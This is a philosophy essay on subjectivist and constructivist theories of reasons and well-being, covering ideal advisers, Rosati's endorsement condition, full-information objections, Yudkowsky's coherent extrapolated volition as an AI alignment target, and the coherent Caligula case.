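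It is harder to say what the condition amounts to. Subjectivists about well-being often say that a person's good must "fit" her, "resonate" with her or not be "alien" to her. This idea has been described as the beating heart of subjectivism, and Königs (2022), in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?*, presents a "No-Beating-Heart Challenge" to it. Königs argues that a statement of the idea can support subjectivism only if it meets three criteria, Distinctness, Exclusiveness and Explicitness, and that no statement meets all three.

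A supporting idea has to differ from the theory it supports, favour that theory over its rivals and be more than a metaphor. Railton's condition shows how hard it is to meet all three requirements. "Not alien" is a metaphor. If we spell it out as "something she would want if she were informed", we have more or less restated the adviser theory, so it can't be an independent reason to accept that theory. If we say instead that Ana's good must suit what she is like, many other theories also meet the condition. Someone who thinks friendship is good for everybody can say that it suits human nature. An observer who approves of Ana's leaving but not her sister's, because only Ana enjoys writing, is also considering what suits each of them.

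Railton's condition is therefore a poor way to separate the theories. The neutral reading doesn't exclude the observer at all, and the informative reading does so by assuming that an adviser is right. A subjectivist could reply that we are more certain that sailing isn't good for Ana than we are of any general theory. That may be true, but a verdict about one case is compatible with many explanations.

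### Whose responses count

| Constraint | Does it exclude Firth's observer? | Does it exclude an ideal adviser? | Does it exclude a reduction to natural facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere judgement brings some motivation | As an account of what moral words mean, but not as a standard of correctness | In the same way if the link has no exceptions; not Smith's if it holds only for rational people | No |
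| Reasons must be reachable from existing motivations (Williams) | As an account of reasons, but not of rightness | Only if the advice goes beyond what the person could reach | No |
| Reasons must move people in so far as they are rational (Korsgaard) | Only if rational people can ignore impartial disapproval | Only if rational people can ignore the advice | No |
| A person's good must not be alien to that person (Railton) | As an account of welfare, if "not alien" means more than "suited to the person" | No | No |

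A critic of constructivism can explain that every entry in the last column is "No" because the constraints only affect how we fill in the response-dependence schema. They replace an impartial stranger with an improved version of the person concerned, and perhaps allow only improvements that person could reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the conditions of Williams, Korsgaard and Smith as variants of one claim about what would move an agent in certain circumstances. So a constructivist who answers the charge of collapse by endorsing internalism moves from Firth towards Railton or Smith, but still has a theory of the same form.

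The critic is right about the form, but it matters considerably whose responses count. In the village clinic case, Firth's observer might disapprove of Ana's leaving while Ana-Plus wanted her to go. One theory also reduces normative facts to the psychology of an imagined stranger and the other to Ana's, but anyone who objects to reducing reasons to psychological facts will object to both.

Internalism may have less to do with that form than the critic supposes, however, since the constraints lack the schema's word "because". According to *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003), Sobel points out that motivation might only track reasons without making it true that we have them. A realist could hold that independent reasons always move people who deliberate well, much as a good thermometer always responds to heat, so accepting an internalist constraint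 doesn't commit anyone to response-dependence.

Street could accept Williams's constraint too. She could say there is a sound route from Ana's motivations to leaving her job because the conclusion follows from Ana's values and the facts. Ana's ability to reach the conclusion would then be a sign that it follows. A response-dependence theorist would say that Ana has a reason to leave because she would reach that conclusion. Williams's wording fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle which is right.

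### The squash player

Constraints that mention improved conditions also risk the conditional fallacy, because the improvement can change the situation that gave the person a reason. Ana has a reason to ask a publisher how long the book will take, but a fully informed Ana would already know, so she wouldn't ask. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes the philosopher Robert Johnson's definition of the fallacy, which is roughly to overlook how the thing we are analysing depends on either half of the "if ... then" statement we use to analyse it.

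Smith's example of the furious squash player, adapted from Gary Watson, illustrates the problem. If the player were fully rational, he would be calm enough to walk over and shake hands, but he is actually so angry that he can't go near his opponent without hitting him.

On the example model, people have reason to do what they would be moved to do if fully rational. The model therefore implies that the angry player has reason to go over and shake hands, which is about the worst thing he could do.

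On Smith's advice model, the desirable act is the one the fully rational player would want the actual player to do. This adviser knows about the actual player's temper and wants him to walk off the court and calm down. According to Overton's (1996) review of the paper in which Smith argues for this model, Smith begins from a connection between the desirability of an act in certain circumstances and the desire one would have to do it in those circumstances if one were fully rational. On the example model, the rational player faces the circumstances himself and his calmness changes them, whereas the advice model keeps the actual player's circumstances, including his rage.

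The adviser can't treat everything about the actual person as part of the circumstances. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016), Tubert points out that a craving for pickles can give someone a reason to eat some, while a desire to drink from a glass that turns out to contain petrol gives no reason to drink. Smith doesn't say how to tell these cases apart. Tubert proposes that the adviser hold fixed the desires that aren't based on other desires. If I wake up wanting to be at the beach, the adviser holds that desire fixed. My desire to take the number 5 bus depends on that desire and on my belief that the bus goes there, so the adviser can reject the desire for the bus if the belief is false.

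Appealing to an adviser avoids the fallacy only if giving the advice doesn't alter the situation. Kate Manne holds that people have a reason to do something only if they would be motivated to do it after an ideal adviser, whom she imagines as a flesh-and-blood human being, had reasoned with them. Hyun describes Ms Introvert, who is lonely after a long time alone but finds all company exhausting. She has an excellent reason to ring an old friend, but after talking to Manne's adviser, she would have had her fill of company and wouldn't want to ring anyone. Manne can deal with some cases by making the conversation very short, but Hyun stipulates that even the shortest one wears Ms Introvert out. Smith's adviser doesn't have this difficulty, because it never talks to anybody and only has wishes about what the actual person does.

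### Johnson's argument

Johnson thinks this solution gives up what made internalism attractive, which was that it tied reasons to motivation. The example model keeps this tie, because someone who has a reason to do something would be moved to do it if rational. The advice model ties reasons to an adviser's wish about what someone else does. The calm player wants the angry one to leave the court but has no desire to leave it himself, and the angry player may want only to hit his opponent. In a passage Tubert quotes, Johnson says the adviser can have this wish even if it is not true that "anyone at all desires to do those things".

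*Good advice and rational action* reports Johnson's conclusion that the advice model collapses into the example model. Smith can restore the tie to motivation by requiring the ideal self to be moved to do what it advises, but then the squash problem returns. Without that requirement, his view is an account of good advice and no longer a form of internalism.

The complaint against Firth's observer was that its approval might have no connection with anything that could move Ana. If an adviser's wishes needn't be able to move her either, the adviser loses one of its main advantages over the observer, though it still starts from her concerns and not from an impartial view of everyone's.

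Smith can answer that a player who believes his rational self would want him to leave the court is irrational if he has no desire to leave. This ties the adviser to motivation, but only through the player's beliefs about the advice. It is a version of judgement internalism, and it establishes no such tie for a player who never considers what his rational self would want.

Sobel uses a similar argument against Williams. He imagines a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tried once but never want to try again. An adviser who has tasted it would recommend it to someone who hasn't, without wanting any more of it. Sobel calls reasons "fragile" if they disappear when someone becomes ideally informed, and "superfragile" if a person can't have them and be moved by them at the same time. He thinks the best subjectivist theories allow for such reasons and must therefore reject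 Williams's internalism.

Robertson replies that Sobel has mistaken the logic of the constraint. The two claims are:

Williams holds that if a fact gives someone a reason to act, then that person can, after sound deliberation, act because of that fact. Sobel holds that the fact cannot both give the person a reason and move the person at the same time.

Both can be true. Some philosophers think that a table made from one piece of wood could have been made from a slightly different piece. It couldn't have been made from both, but that doesn't show that it couldn't have been made from the other. Robertson also denies that the taste is a superfragile reason. The reason to try the food is that it has an unusual taste people have never experienced, and someone who hears about it can be moved by that fact.

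The squash player is less of a problem for Williams than for Smith's original formula, because a furious player can notice that he is about to lose control and walk off for that reason. Williams's constraint requires no more than that he think clearly about this one question for a moment, which he can do without being calm or fully rational. Johnson's argument is therefore powerful against theories that require full rationality, but people can often be moved to act by recognising their own weaknesses while they still have them.

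Robertson does find a case that seems to break the tie altogether. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill will cure her, but it causes extreme and everlasting pain in anyone who takes it while able to deliberate soundly, even if only once. Emma seems to have a very good reason to take the pill, yet any version of her who could work this out would have every reason not to. An adviser gives the right answer here, because a rational Emma would want the actual Emma to take the pill. Robertson admits that the case is contrived and isn't certain that it refutes Williams, but it shows that the advice model can account for a reason that a condition about the agent's own deliberation apparently can't.

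Tubert tries to keep the adviser and restore the tie to motivation. On her account, a person's circumstances include what that person is capable of, as well as the desires that don't depend on others. Just as we wouldn't advise a friend to fly to work by flapping her arms, Tubert thinks a good adviser wouldn't recommend acting on considerations that the person can't recognise or respond to. Every reason the adviser generates could then move the person. She uses this argument against Smith and Philip Pettit, who think the advice model also allows for external reasons, where the adviser wants the person to do something for reasons the person can't appreciate.

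This works if the adviser is giving advice, which is useless to someone who can't take it in, but not if the adviser only has wishes. Tubert treats advising and wanting as more or less interchangeable. Suppose the squash player is too angry to see that he is dangerous, but would go home if someone mentioned that dinner was ready. His rational self would surely want him to go home, and would want it because he is dangerous. The player can do what his adviser wants, but not for his adviser's reason. So wishes of the kind Pettit and Smith describe are possible, and a theory that ties reasons to them doesn't guarantee that a reason could move the person who has it.

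*Good advice and rational action* argues that people can take advice only from other people. If that is right, insisting on real advice has the drawback of moving the advice model towards some form of externalism.

Street's account also gives Emma and the squash player the right reasons. Emma's desire to be well and the facts together entail that she has a reason to take the pill. The player presumably has values that count against hitting people, so he has a reason to leave the court. Neither reason depends on how a calmer or cleverer version of them would respond. But Emma can't put her values and the facts together, and the player may be too angry to try. Street's account therefore ties their reasons to what they value without ensuring that those reasons could ever motivate them.

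## Requiring that agents endorse their own idealisation

Suppose a theorist imagines an improved Ana who has complete information and a new taste for adventure. This Ana would love competitive sailing, so sailing passes the test that something can be good for a person only if it would attract an improved version of that person. The actual Ana could object that she never agreed that a taste for adventure was an improvement. Connie Rosati thinks any account of a person's good has to take this objection seriously.

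### Rosati's two conditions

Rosati calls her proposal, from *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), "two-tier internalism". Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains that it uses the idea of "ordinary optimal conditions", which are the conditions most of us are in most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. According to Rosati, something is good for Ana only if there are some better conditions, C, for which two things are true:

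> 1. If Ana were in C and thought about her actual situation as someone about to return to it, she would want the thing for her actual self.
>
> 2. In ordinary optimal conditions, Ana cares about what she would want for herself if she were in C.

The first condition is close to Railton's account of Lonnie-Plus. It asks Ana to think as someone about to return to her own life, which gives her a stake in the advice. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) shows why an adviser might need such a stake. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects John's goals and not the neighbour's good. Similarly, an adviser who wanted a life of hard work for Ana and a life of leisure for itself might be unkind. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent towards Ana means wanting what is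 good for her, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for her.

The second condition excludes the taste for adventure, unless Ana cares what a more adventurous version of herself would want. It doesn't require her to be drawn to what that version would want. Similarly, Lonnie can dislike the thought of clear liquids, as long as he cares what he would want if he knew more about his illness.

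A constraint on motivation alone would include only the first condition. Rosati's 1995 paper on full-information accounts of the good contains an example that separates the two conditions. Someone freely points out his friends' faults. An adviser who fully understood how his friends feel about this would have to empathise with them, and might then want him to stop. But if he has no empathy himself, he may not care what an empathetic version of him would want. Kurt Norlin, who reviewed the paper that year, compares him to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order a chocolate pie.

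Tact may seem good for this man whether or not he cares about it. Rosati's condition concerns only what is good for him, so it doesn't excuse his behaviour. He may also wish he were kinder, even though he rarely feels sympathy. Rosati complains that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count a person's ideals among those motivations. The wish to be kinder would then give the man a reason of his own to listen to the empathetic adviser, although a man who was content to be blunt would have no such reason.

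### Does endorsement block the reduction?

A critic can say that Rosati has just added a second response to the response-dependence schema. The improved Ana wants something, and the actual Ana cares about what the improved Ana wants. Both are psychological facts. Rosati offers only a necessary condition, so Railton could add it to his own account and still reduce Ana's good to facts about her psychology.

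A defender of Rosati might answer that accepting someone's authority is more than caring what they want. Ana may care what a violent neighbour wants her to do, because he will slash her tyres if she refuses, but she need not think his wishes show what is good for her. To accept the authority of an improved self, she has to think that she *should* be guided by it. But if this "should" is part of the account, the account no longer reduces everything normative to psychology.

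Shemmer's own attempt to improve Railton's theory shows how easily such a theory can come to rely on a normative term. He proposes that an adviser should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. She needn't understand the justification herself, but someone she reasonably trusts must be able to. In his example, the adviser converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. The actual person may have no reason to convert too, even if the adviser would like her to. This seems right, but "reasonably" now needs an explanation, and the constructivist faces the same choice as before between leaving it unexplained and reducing it.

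Requiring endorsement doesn't by itself block the reduction. Whether the account is reductive depends on whether endorsing is a purely psychological state or a normative judgement whose content we can't explain in non-normative terms.

Requiring endorsement does change the explanation, though. Firth's observer counts because of its traits, whatever Ana thinks of it. If the improved Ana counts partly because the actual Ana accepts her authority, she is more like the wise friend whose advice, on Street's theory, matters only because Ana values it. The theorist can also give a better answer to Enoch's question about why responses need idealising, which is that Ana herself gives more weight to her better-informed opinions. Even if both theories are reductions, this one differs from Firth's because it starts from what Ana accepts rather than from the psychology of a stranger.

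Rosati requires conditions in which people reliably want what is good for them and which everyone accepts as authoritative. Hawkins doubts that any conditions can meet both requirements. One of her examples is Maud, an ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, Maud would do best to change her religious outlook so that she could enjoy herself. But she may not accept the authority of the conditions in which she would recognise this. People disagree about what makes someone a good judge, and many are content to rely on judgements made with little information.

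This objection assumes that what is good for Maud is settled before we ask which conditions reveal it. A constructivist could say instead that her good depends on whichever conditions she accepts. Any conditions that do one of the two jobs would then also do the other. But if Maud thinks that only prolonged fasting makes people good judges of their lives, her good will depend on what she would want after prolonged fasting. And if she doesn't care what she would want under any better conditions, Rosati's second condition implies that nothing is good for her. These consequences make it hard to treat acceptance as the whole explanation.

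Hawkins proposes a simpler constraint, which requires a connection with a person's present motivation only for goods she already has. Samia writes for a newspaper, but she takes no pleasure in it, finds it draining and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her now. Hawkins thinks possible future goods need no such connection, because getting them may require someone to change a great deal. Martha, an artist, might have the best life open to her if she took a medicine that ended her depressions and made her less creative, yet she might not want that life at all. Hawkins's constraint explains why it is odd to call writing good for Samia without mentioning an improved self, but it gives Martha no say in whether becoming a different sort of person would be an improvement, which was the question that made endorsement seem important.

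### The trouble with full information

Most people would give some authority to a better-informed version of themselves, but they might be less willing to if they knew what becoming fully informed would involve.

In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) points out that we can represent the same fact in different ways, and that these can affect our desires differently. Ana might learn that she will be alone for most of her year off by reading a timetable, watching a film of an empty kitchen or imagining the silence after breakfast. Each could give her equally accurate knowledge but leave her feeling quite differently about the year. Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't settle which one to use, because a film can be vivid about the silence or about the letters on the table.

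The order in which Ana learns things can matter too. Suppose we rate her inclination to leave her job from 0 to 10. She starts at 5 and will leave if she ends above 5. Reading her father's letters moves her halfway from her current rating to 10, and hearing from a publisher how few people read memoirs moves her halfway from her current rating to 0.

| Order of learning | At the start | After one piece of information | After both | Result |
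|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, then publisher | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | She stays |
| Publisher, then letters | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | She leaves |

She ends up knowing the same things in both cases. Averaging the two results gives 5, which is where she began. An ideally rational believer who updates on evidence one piece at a time should reach the same beliefs in either order, but vivid experiences don't have to affect desires that way. A fully informed Ana would also know that the order had influenced her and might try to correct for it, but she would have to use the attitudes that this order had given her.

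Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a difficulty about comparing whole lives. An adviser could read a report on each life Ana might lead, but some things about a life may be impossible to learn without living it. If so, the adviser has to live them all. If it remembers each life when it begins the next, it will come to the later ones with experience Ana would not have, which is the problem Sobel illustrated with first kisses. If it forgets each life before beginning the next, it can experience them as Ana would, but it might judge the same two lives differently at different times. For example, it might prefer a year with the memoir to a year at work when it has just lived the first, but change its mind after living the second. We would need some way to combine these verdicts, and it isn't clear that giving the adviser all its memories back at once would provide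 one.

In her 1995 paper, Rosati goes further and questions whether one mind could appreciate all these lives. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means developing some sensibilities and stifling others, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

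Norlin doesn't think Rosati shows that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to theories that require people to know everything about their options. A theory could appeal instead to what someone would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. Such an adviser would know much less than Lonnie-Plus, but the change fits well with the endorsement constraint, because Ana is more likely to care about the opinions of someone she could become.

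Other replies to Sobel and Rosati appear in *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by the writer Gwern. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can know what a life is like, and assess it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Gwern objects to Sobel's demand that the adviser never make a mistake, because followers of any moral theory will sometimes be unable to work out what it requires. For example, a utilitarian might find a bomb that will explode if a certain computer program ever stops running, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

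One reader of the essay is puzzled by the difficulty, since we can surely judge that Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, has a better life than Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Another reader replies that we can also see at a glance that some computer programs will stop, although no method works for all programs. Easy cases like this one don't show that every comparison has an answer.

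How much this matters depends on the adviser's role. If we use it to find out what is good for Ana, we can tolerate some mistakes, as Gwern suggests. But if its preferences are what *make* something good for her, conflicting preferences mean that there is no fact about which life is better for her. A constructivist could accept this in close cases. Some lives may be incomparable, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. It would be harder to accept if the conflicts extended to most of Ana's important choices.

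### Who endorses the conditions?

Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions already involve some idealisation, since they exclude Ana's opinions when she is drunk or despairing. This seems sensible, but we can ask why her sober opinion about who has authority should count. Perhaps she would endorse giving it that role if she were better informed. Then we need to know why the better-informed Ana's endorsement counts. If it counts because a still better version of her would endorse it, the explanation never ends.

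We could require only that Ana's actual attitudes endorse the idealisation. People often trust a procedure more than their own opinion about its result, as players do when they agree on a referee before a match. So Ana can sensibly defer to her better-informed self about the memoir without first asking that self whether to defer. Nor does she have to endorse her own endorsement. If every endorsement needed a prior one, she would face a regress like the one Lewis Carroll described and could never defer to anyone.

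But Ana could defer to the wrong person. Suppose she accepts the authority of whatever she would want after a month with a spiritual teacher, because she believes, falsely, that he has helped thousands of people. We could correct this mistake, but then we would be idealising the attitudes that were supposed to end the regress. Her attitudes are also incomplete. She probably has no opinion on whether an adviser should read the letters before talking to the publisher, or whether it should forget each life before living the next.

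Another possibility is to look for a stable point, an idealisation that someone would approve of after going through it. There may be more than one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hasn't read it thinks reading it would corrupt him. If he reads it, he will think it has shown him a more compelling way to live. Reading the book and avoiding it are both stable, so stability doesn't determine which he should do. There might also be no stable point. If a month with her father's letters would convince Ana that she ought to listen to her employer, and a month listening to her employer would convince her to trust the letters, each idealisation would lead her to favour the other.

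A constructivist could require the agent to approve of a procedure both before and after undergoing it. This rules out the novel, since the altruist doesn't approve of it beforehand. It also rules out any book that could change his mind for the better but that he now distrusts for bad reasons.

Constitutive norms would end the regress differently. If anyone who values anything must accept consistency, for example, Ana can't reject its authority and still have values. But the norms that seem most plausibly constitutive left her three conflicting judgements unresolved, and they don't settle how she should become better informed. Their authority also doesn't come from her acceptance, so a theorist who relies on them returns to Street's or Korsgaard's answer to the charge of collapse, and the endorsement constraint adds little.

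A theory like Rosati's therefore works best if it relies on what Ana accepts once she is no longer wrong about any obvious facts, though many questions about how to idealise her will then have no answer.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A proposal about the goals of artificial intelligence has the same structure. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligent AI should do if its designers could reliably give it any task. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A but his *volition* is for box B, and that giving him box A wouldn't help him.

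Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It should act where these wishes agree, and the wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He says a person's volition should reflect only the desires and aspects of personality that the person would want it to reflect. The AI therefore checks whether a person wants a desire included before it works out that person's volition.

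For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. This is a rationalisation, and his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to. Yudkowsky would leave the decision to kill out of Fred's volition. This is an endorsement constraint, because Fred's own attitudes help determine which parts of him count towards his volition.

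Yudkowsky's requirement differs slightly from Rosati's, which depends on what people care about in ordinary conditions. His phrase "would want" leaves room for an improved version of Fred, the person in his example, to decide what to include. Yudkowsky also requires the procedure to be consistent under reflection, and allows it to rewrite or replace itself. This amounts to looking for a stable point, and if there are several, the one the AI reaches may depend on the procedure its designers started with.

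Yudkowsky does limit how far the AI relies on people unlike us. He calls an extrapolation short-distance if the actual person would readily agree with it after hearing it explained, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He proposes that long-distance wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

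None of this requires a theory of what value is. Yudkowsky presents the proposal as a choice of "something nice to do with the AI", and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a "proposed thing-to-do". We can read it as a rule for choosing target values, like Ana's instructions to her trustee, and people can support such a rule whatever their view of metaethics.

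On this reading, the proposal doesn't collapse into an ideal-observer theory, because it isn't a rival account of normative facts. The objections to full information also weaken, since a rule can be worth following even if it sometimes gives the wrong result. But the designers still have to choose an order of learning and a way to combine conflicting wishes, and they can't leave these questions open as a philosopher might.

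Two papers from 2026 raise problems for any such rule, although their main targets are different. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that even coherent preferences often lead societies to fail, and that a fair procedure among people with bad values may endorse those values. They would train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. If Fred wanted to become a more consistent bigot, extrapolating him as he wished wouldn't obviously help. Yet Kazeev and Phan defend their limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This also appeals to idealised endorsement, though the researchers do the reflecting in advance.

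*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and communities should decide for themselves which goals an AI system pursues. It contrasts "consented guidance", which users authorise, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines the users' goals for them. An AI that predicts what Fred would endorse still doesn't have his permission, even if the prediction is more accurate than his own answer would be. Yudkowsky shares some of this concern when it comes to humans helping each other. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good", but that AI calls for different precautions.

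### Leaving the choice to the agent

Carlsmith questions the theory of value on which things are valuable relative to a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. He had thought of it as his best guess about metaethics. His main worry is that different ways of idealising people lead to different values, and that nothing makes one of those ways the right one.

He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written into its code. We could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence while keeping its goal fixed, but we could find out what it valued just by reading the code, without idealising it. People, however, have a tangle of attitudes. Idealising them has to turn that tangle into coherent values, but brainwashing can do that too. If there are no independent facts about value, we can't distinguish idealisation from brainwashing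 by which one makes people better at detecting such facts.

Defining brainwashing as influence that would have worked regardless of its content seems too broad, and may also be too narrow. It covers a speaker who could persuade you of anything, and such a speaker is a poor guide to what to value. But it also covers the way people become attached to whichever town they happen to grow up in, which we don't usually think of as brainwashing. It could leave out the egoist novel, which may persuade people because of what is in it.

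Full information doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith imagines that a fully informed version of himself would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and he warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether this means that galaxy Joe sees something precious or has turned into an alien.

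Carlsmith concludes that we can decide how much authority to give various procedures and hypothetical selves, but we can't rely on them to settle what to value. He thinks people have to create themselves, often here and now. He allows that strong empirical assumptions could change this. If nearly every reasonable way of idealising Ana led her to the same view about the memoir, she wouldn't need to choose among them. The argument is therefore weakest where someone has made a simple mistake, as Fred has about the boxes, and strongest where becoming better informed would also change what the person is like.

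If Carlsmith is right, the endorsement constraint doesn't give Ana a standard she can apply without making further choices. A theory that accepts this differs from Firth's, because no observer or adviser has authority until she grants it. But Ana may want to know whom she *should* trust, and on this theory her choice confers the authority, so it can't be wrong unless something else she values counts against it.

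## When ideal deliberators disagree

Ana may have trouble deciding which improved version of herself to trust. A theorist who wants one answer for everybody has a harder problem, because people start from different values, and correcting their mistakes may not make them agree.

Brandt objected that two beings with all the traits Firth gives the ideal observer might still react differently to the same act. An ideal-observer theorist can respond by adding traits, such as a particular temperament, until every being that fits the description reacts the same way. The verdict then holds for everyone, including people who would never care about it. A constructivist who starts from each agent's own values can't remove disagreement this way. Ana can reach her conclusion from what she already cares about, but that also means it may be true only of her.

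### The coherent Caligula

The standard test case, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. He has all the facts, he takes effective means to his ends, and his values don't conflict. On Street's theory, he has no reason not to torture people for fun.

Street uses this kind of case to divide thoroughgoing constructivists into two camps. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they disagree about whether formal conditions such as consistency lead everyone to the same reasons. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think they do, so even Caligula must be wrong about his reasons. Humean constructivists such as Street disagree, because they think people's reasons depend largely on the values they start with. *Applications in Metaethics* denies that this is the only difference between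 Street and Korsgaard. That seems right, since Korsgaard begins with what it takes to be an agent, while Street begins with what an agent's judgements entail.

Many philosophers think Street's verdict is wrong. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) writes that the usual complaint is that constructivism produces both too many reasons and too few. It gives Caligula a reason to torture the innocent, and it gives someone wholly indifferent to a person on fire no reason to put out the flames.

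Street accepts the verdict. She thinks realism is untenable and the Kantian arguments fail, which leaves only the Humean view. She also denies that our moral commitments lose their force if they are contingent. Similarly, Ana loves her father because she happened to be his daughter, and realising this doesn't make her love him any less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman replies that love's power to move us is different from its authority. The comparison with love explains why we can go on caring about Caligula's victims and why we may have excellent reasons to lock him up, but it doesn't make it any easier to believe that he has no reason to stop.

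*Applications in Metaethics*, a handout, also raises a problem for the principle that leads to the verdict. Suppose Caligula judges that his guards have conclusive reason to torture a prisoner, and that they can do so only by fetching a rope. By his own standards, they have a reason to fetch it, but nobody would conclude that they really have one. Yet Street thinks the same sort of inference establishes what Caligula himself has reason to do. *Applications in Metaethics* leaves open whether she is right, but says she is making a substantive assumption about reasons, one we can't derive from the concept of valuing. If so, someone who finds the verdict on Caligula incredible can reject the assumption without misunderstanding what valuing is.

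### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's best-known example of this kind is about prudence. A man cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, whatever else the man wanted. On Street's theory, if the man's values are coherent, he has no reason on Monday to avoid the agony.

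Street argues that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two versions of him she considers. The first man stops being indifferent as soon as Tuesday begins, and then regrets scheduling his operation for that day. He is in conflict with his earlier self, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. The second man, Indy, stays indifferent even while in pain. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so choosing Tuesday for the operation is sensible for him.

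The post's objection is that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To test him, we could offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday, and the Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

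This is a good test because it keeps the suffering the same and changes only the day. Street could still say that someone who chose Tuesday would be making no mistake, but that verdict looks wrong even after we have imagined the case in detail, and Indy would no longer help to make it believable.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard denies that Caligula can be coherent, because she thinks that anyone who values anything must value humanity, meaning the capacity for rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument starts from people's ability to step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, which means they need reasons. It then moves from the value people give their own ends to the value of their own humanity, and then to the value of other people's humanity.

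If the argument works, valuing anything, even torture, commits Caligula to valuing his victims' humanity. His values then conflict, so he isn't coherent after all.

The example of medicine and disease already cast doubt on the first of these moves. Some critics add that Korsgaard can make that move only by assuming that humanity is valuable independently of anyone's valuing it, which is what realists believe.

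Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's is even harder to defend against Caligula. He might value his capacity for choice because it is *his*, and admit that his victims have just as much ground for valuing theirs. Korsgaard replies that nobody could have reasons that count only for them, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. But a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to save his queen, and take it anyway. Caligula can likewise understand why his victim wants him to stop without treating that as a reason to stop. Korsgaard needs to assume that recognising someone else's reason means giving it some weight, and Caligula recognises his victim's reason without giving it any.

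Even a successful argument for a principle about humanity might not produce a single answer about what to do. Walden points out that it is unclear how to apply such a principle to particular cases, such as whether it always requires me to leave a note when I dent your car, or whether it requires me to break one man's arm to save fifty other people from death. Two people could both value humanity and disagree about these cases.

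If Korsgaard's argument worked, it would still separate her theory from ideal-observer theory. Caligula would have to respect his victims because of what his own valuing involved, and an impartial observer's approval would play no part in the explanation.

### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

Smith hoped to reach a single answer through agreement among rational agents. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he claimed that people have normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that "all" has to mean every *possible* rational agent. If everyone who actually existed wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be accidental, because in another possible world everyone might agree on something else.

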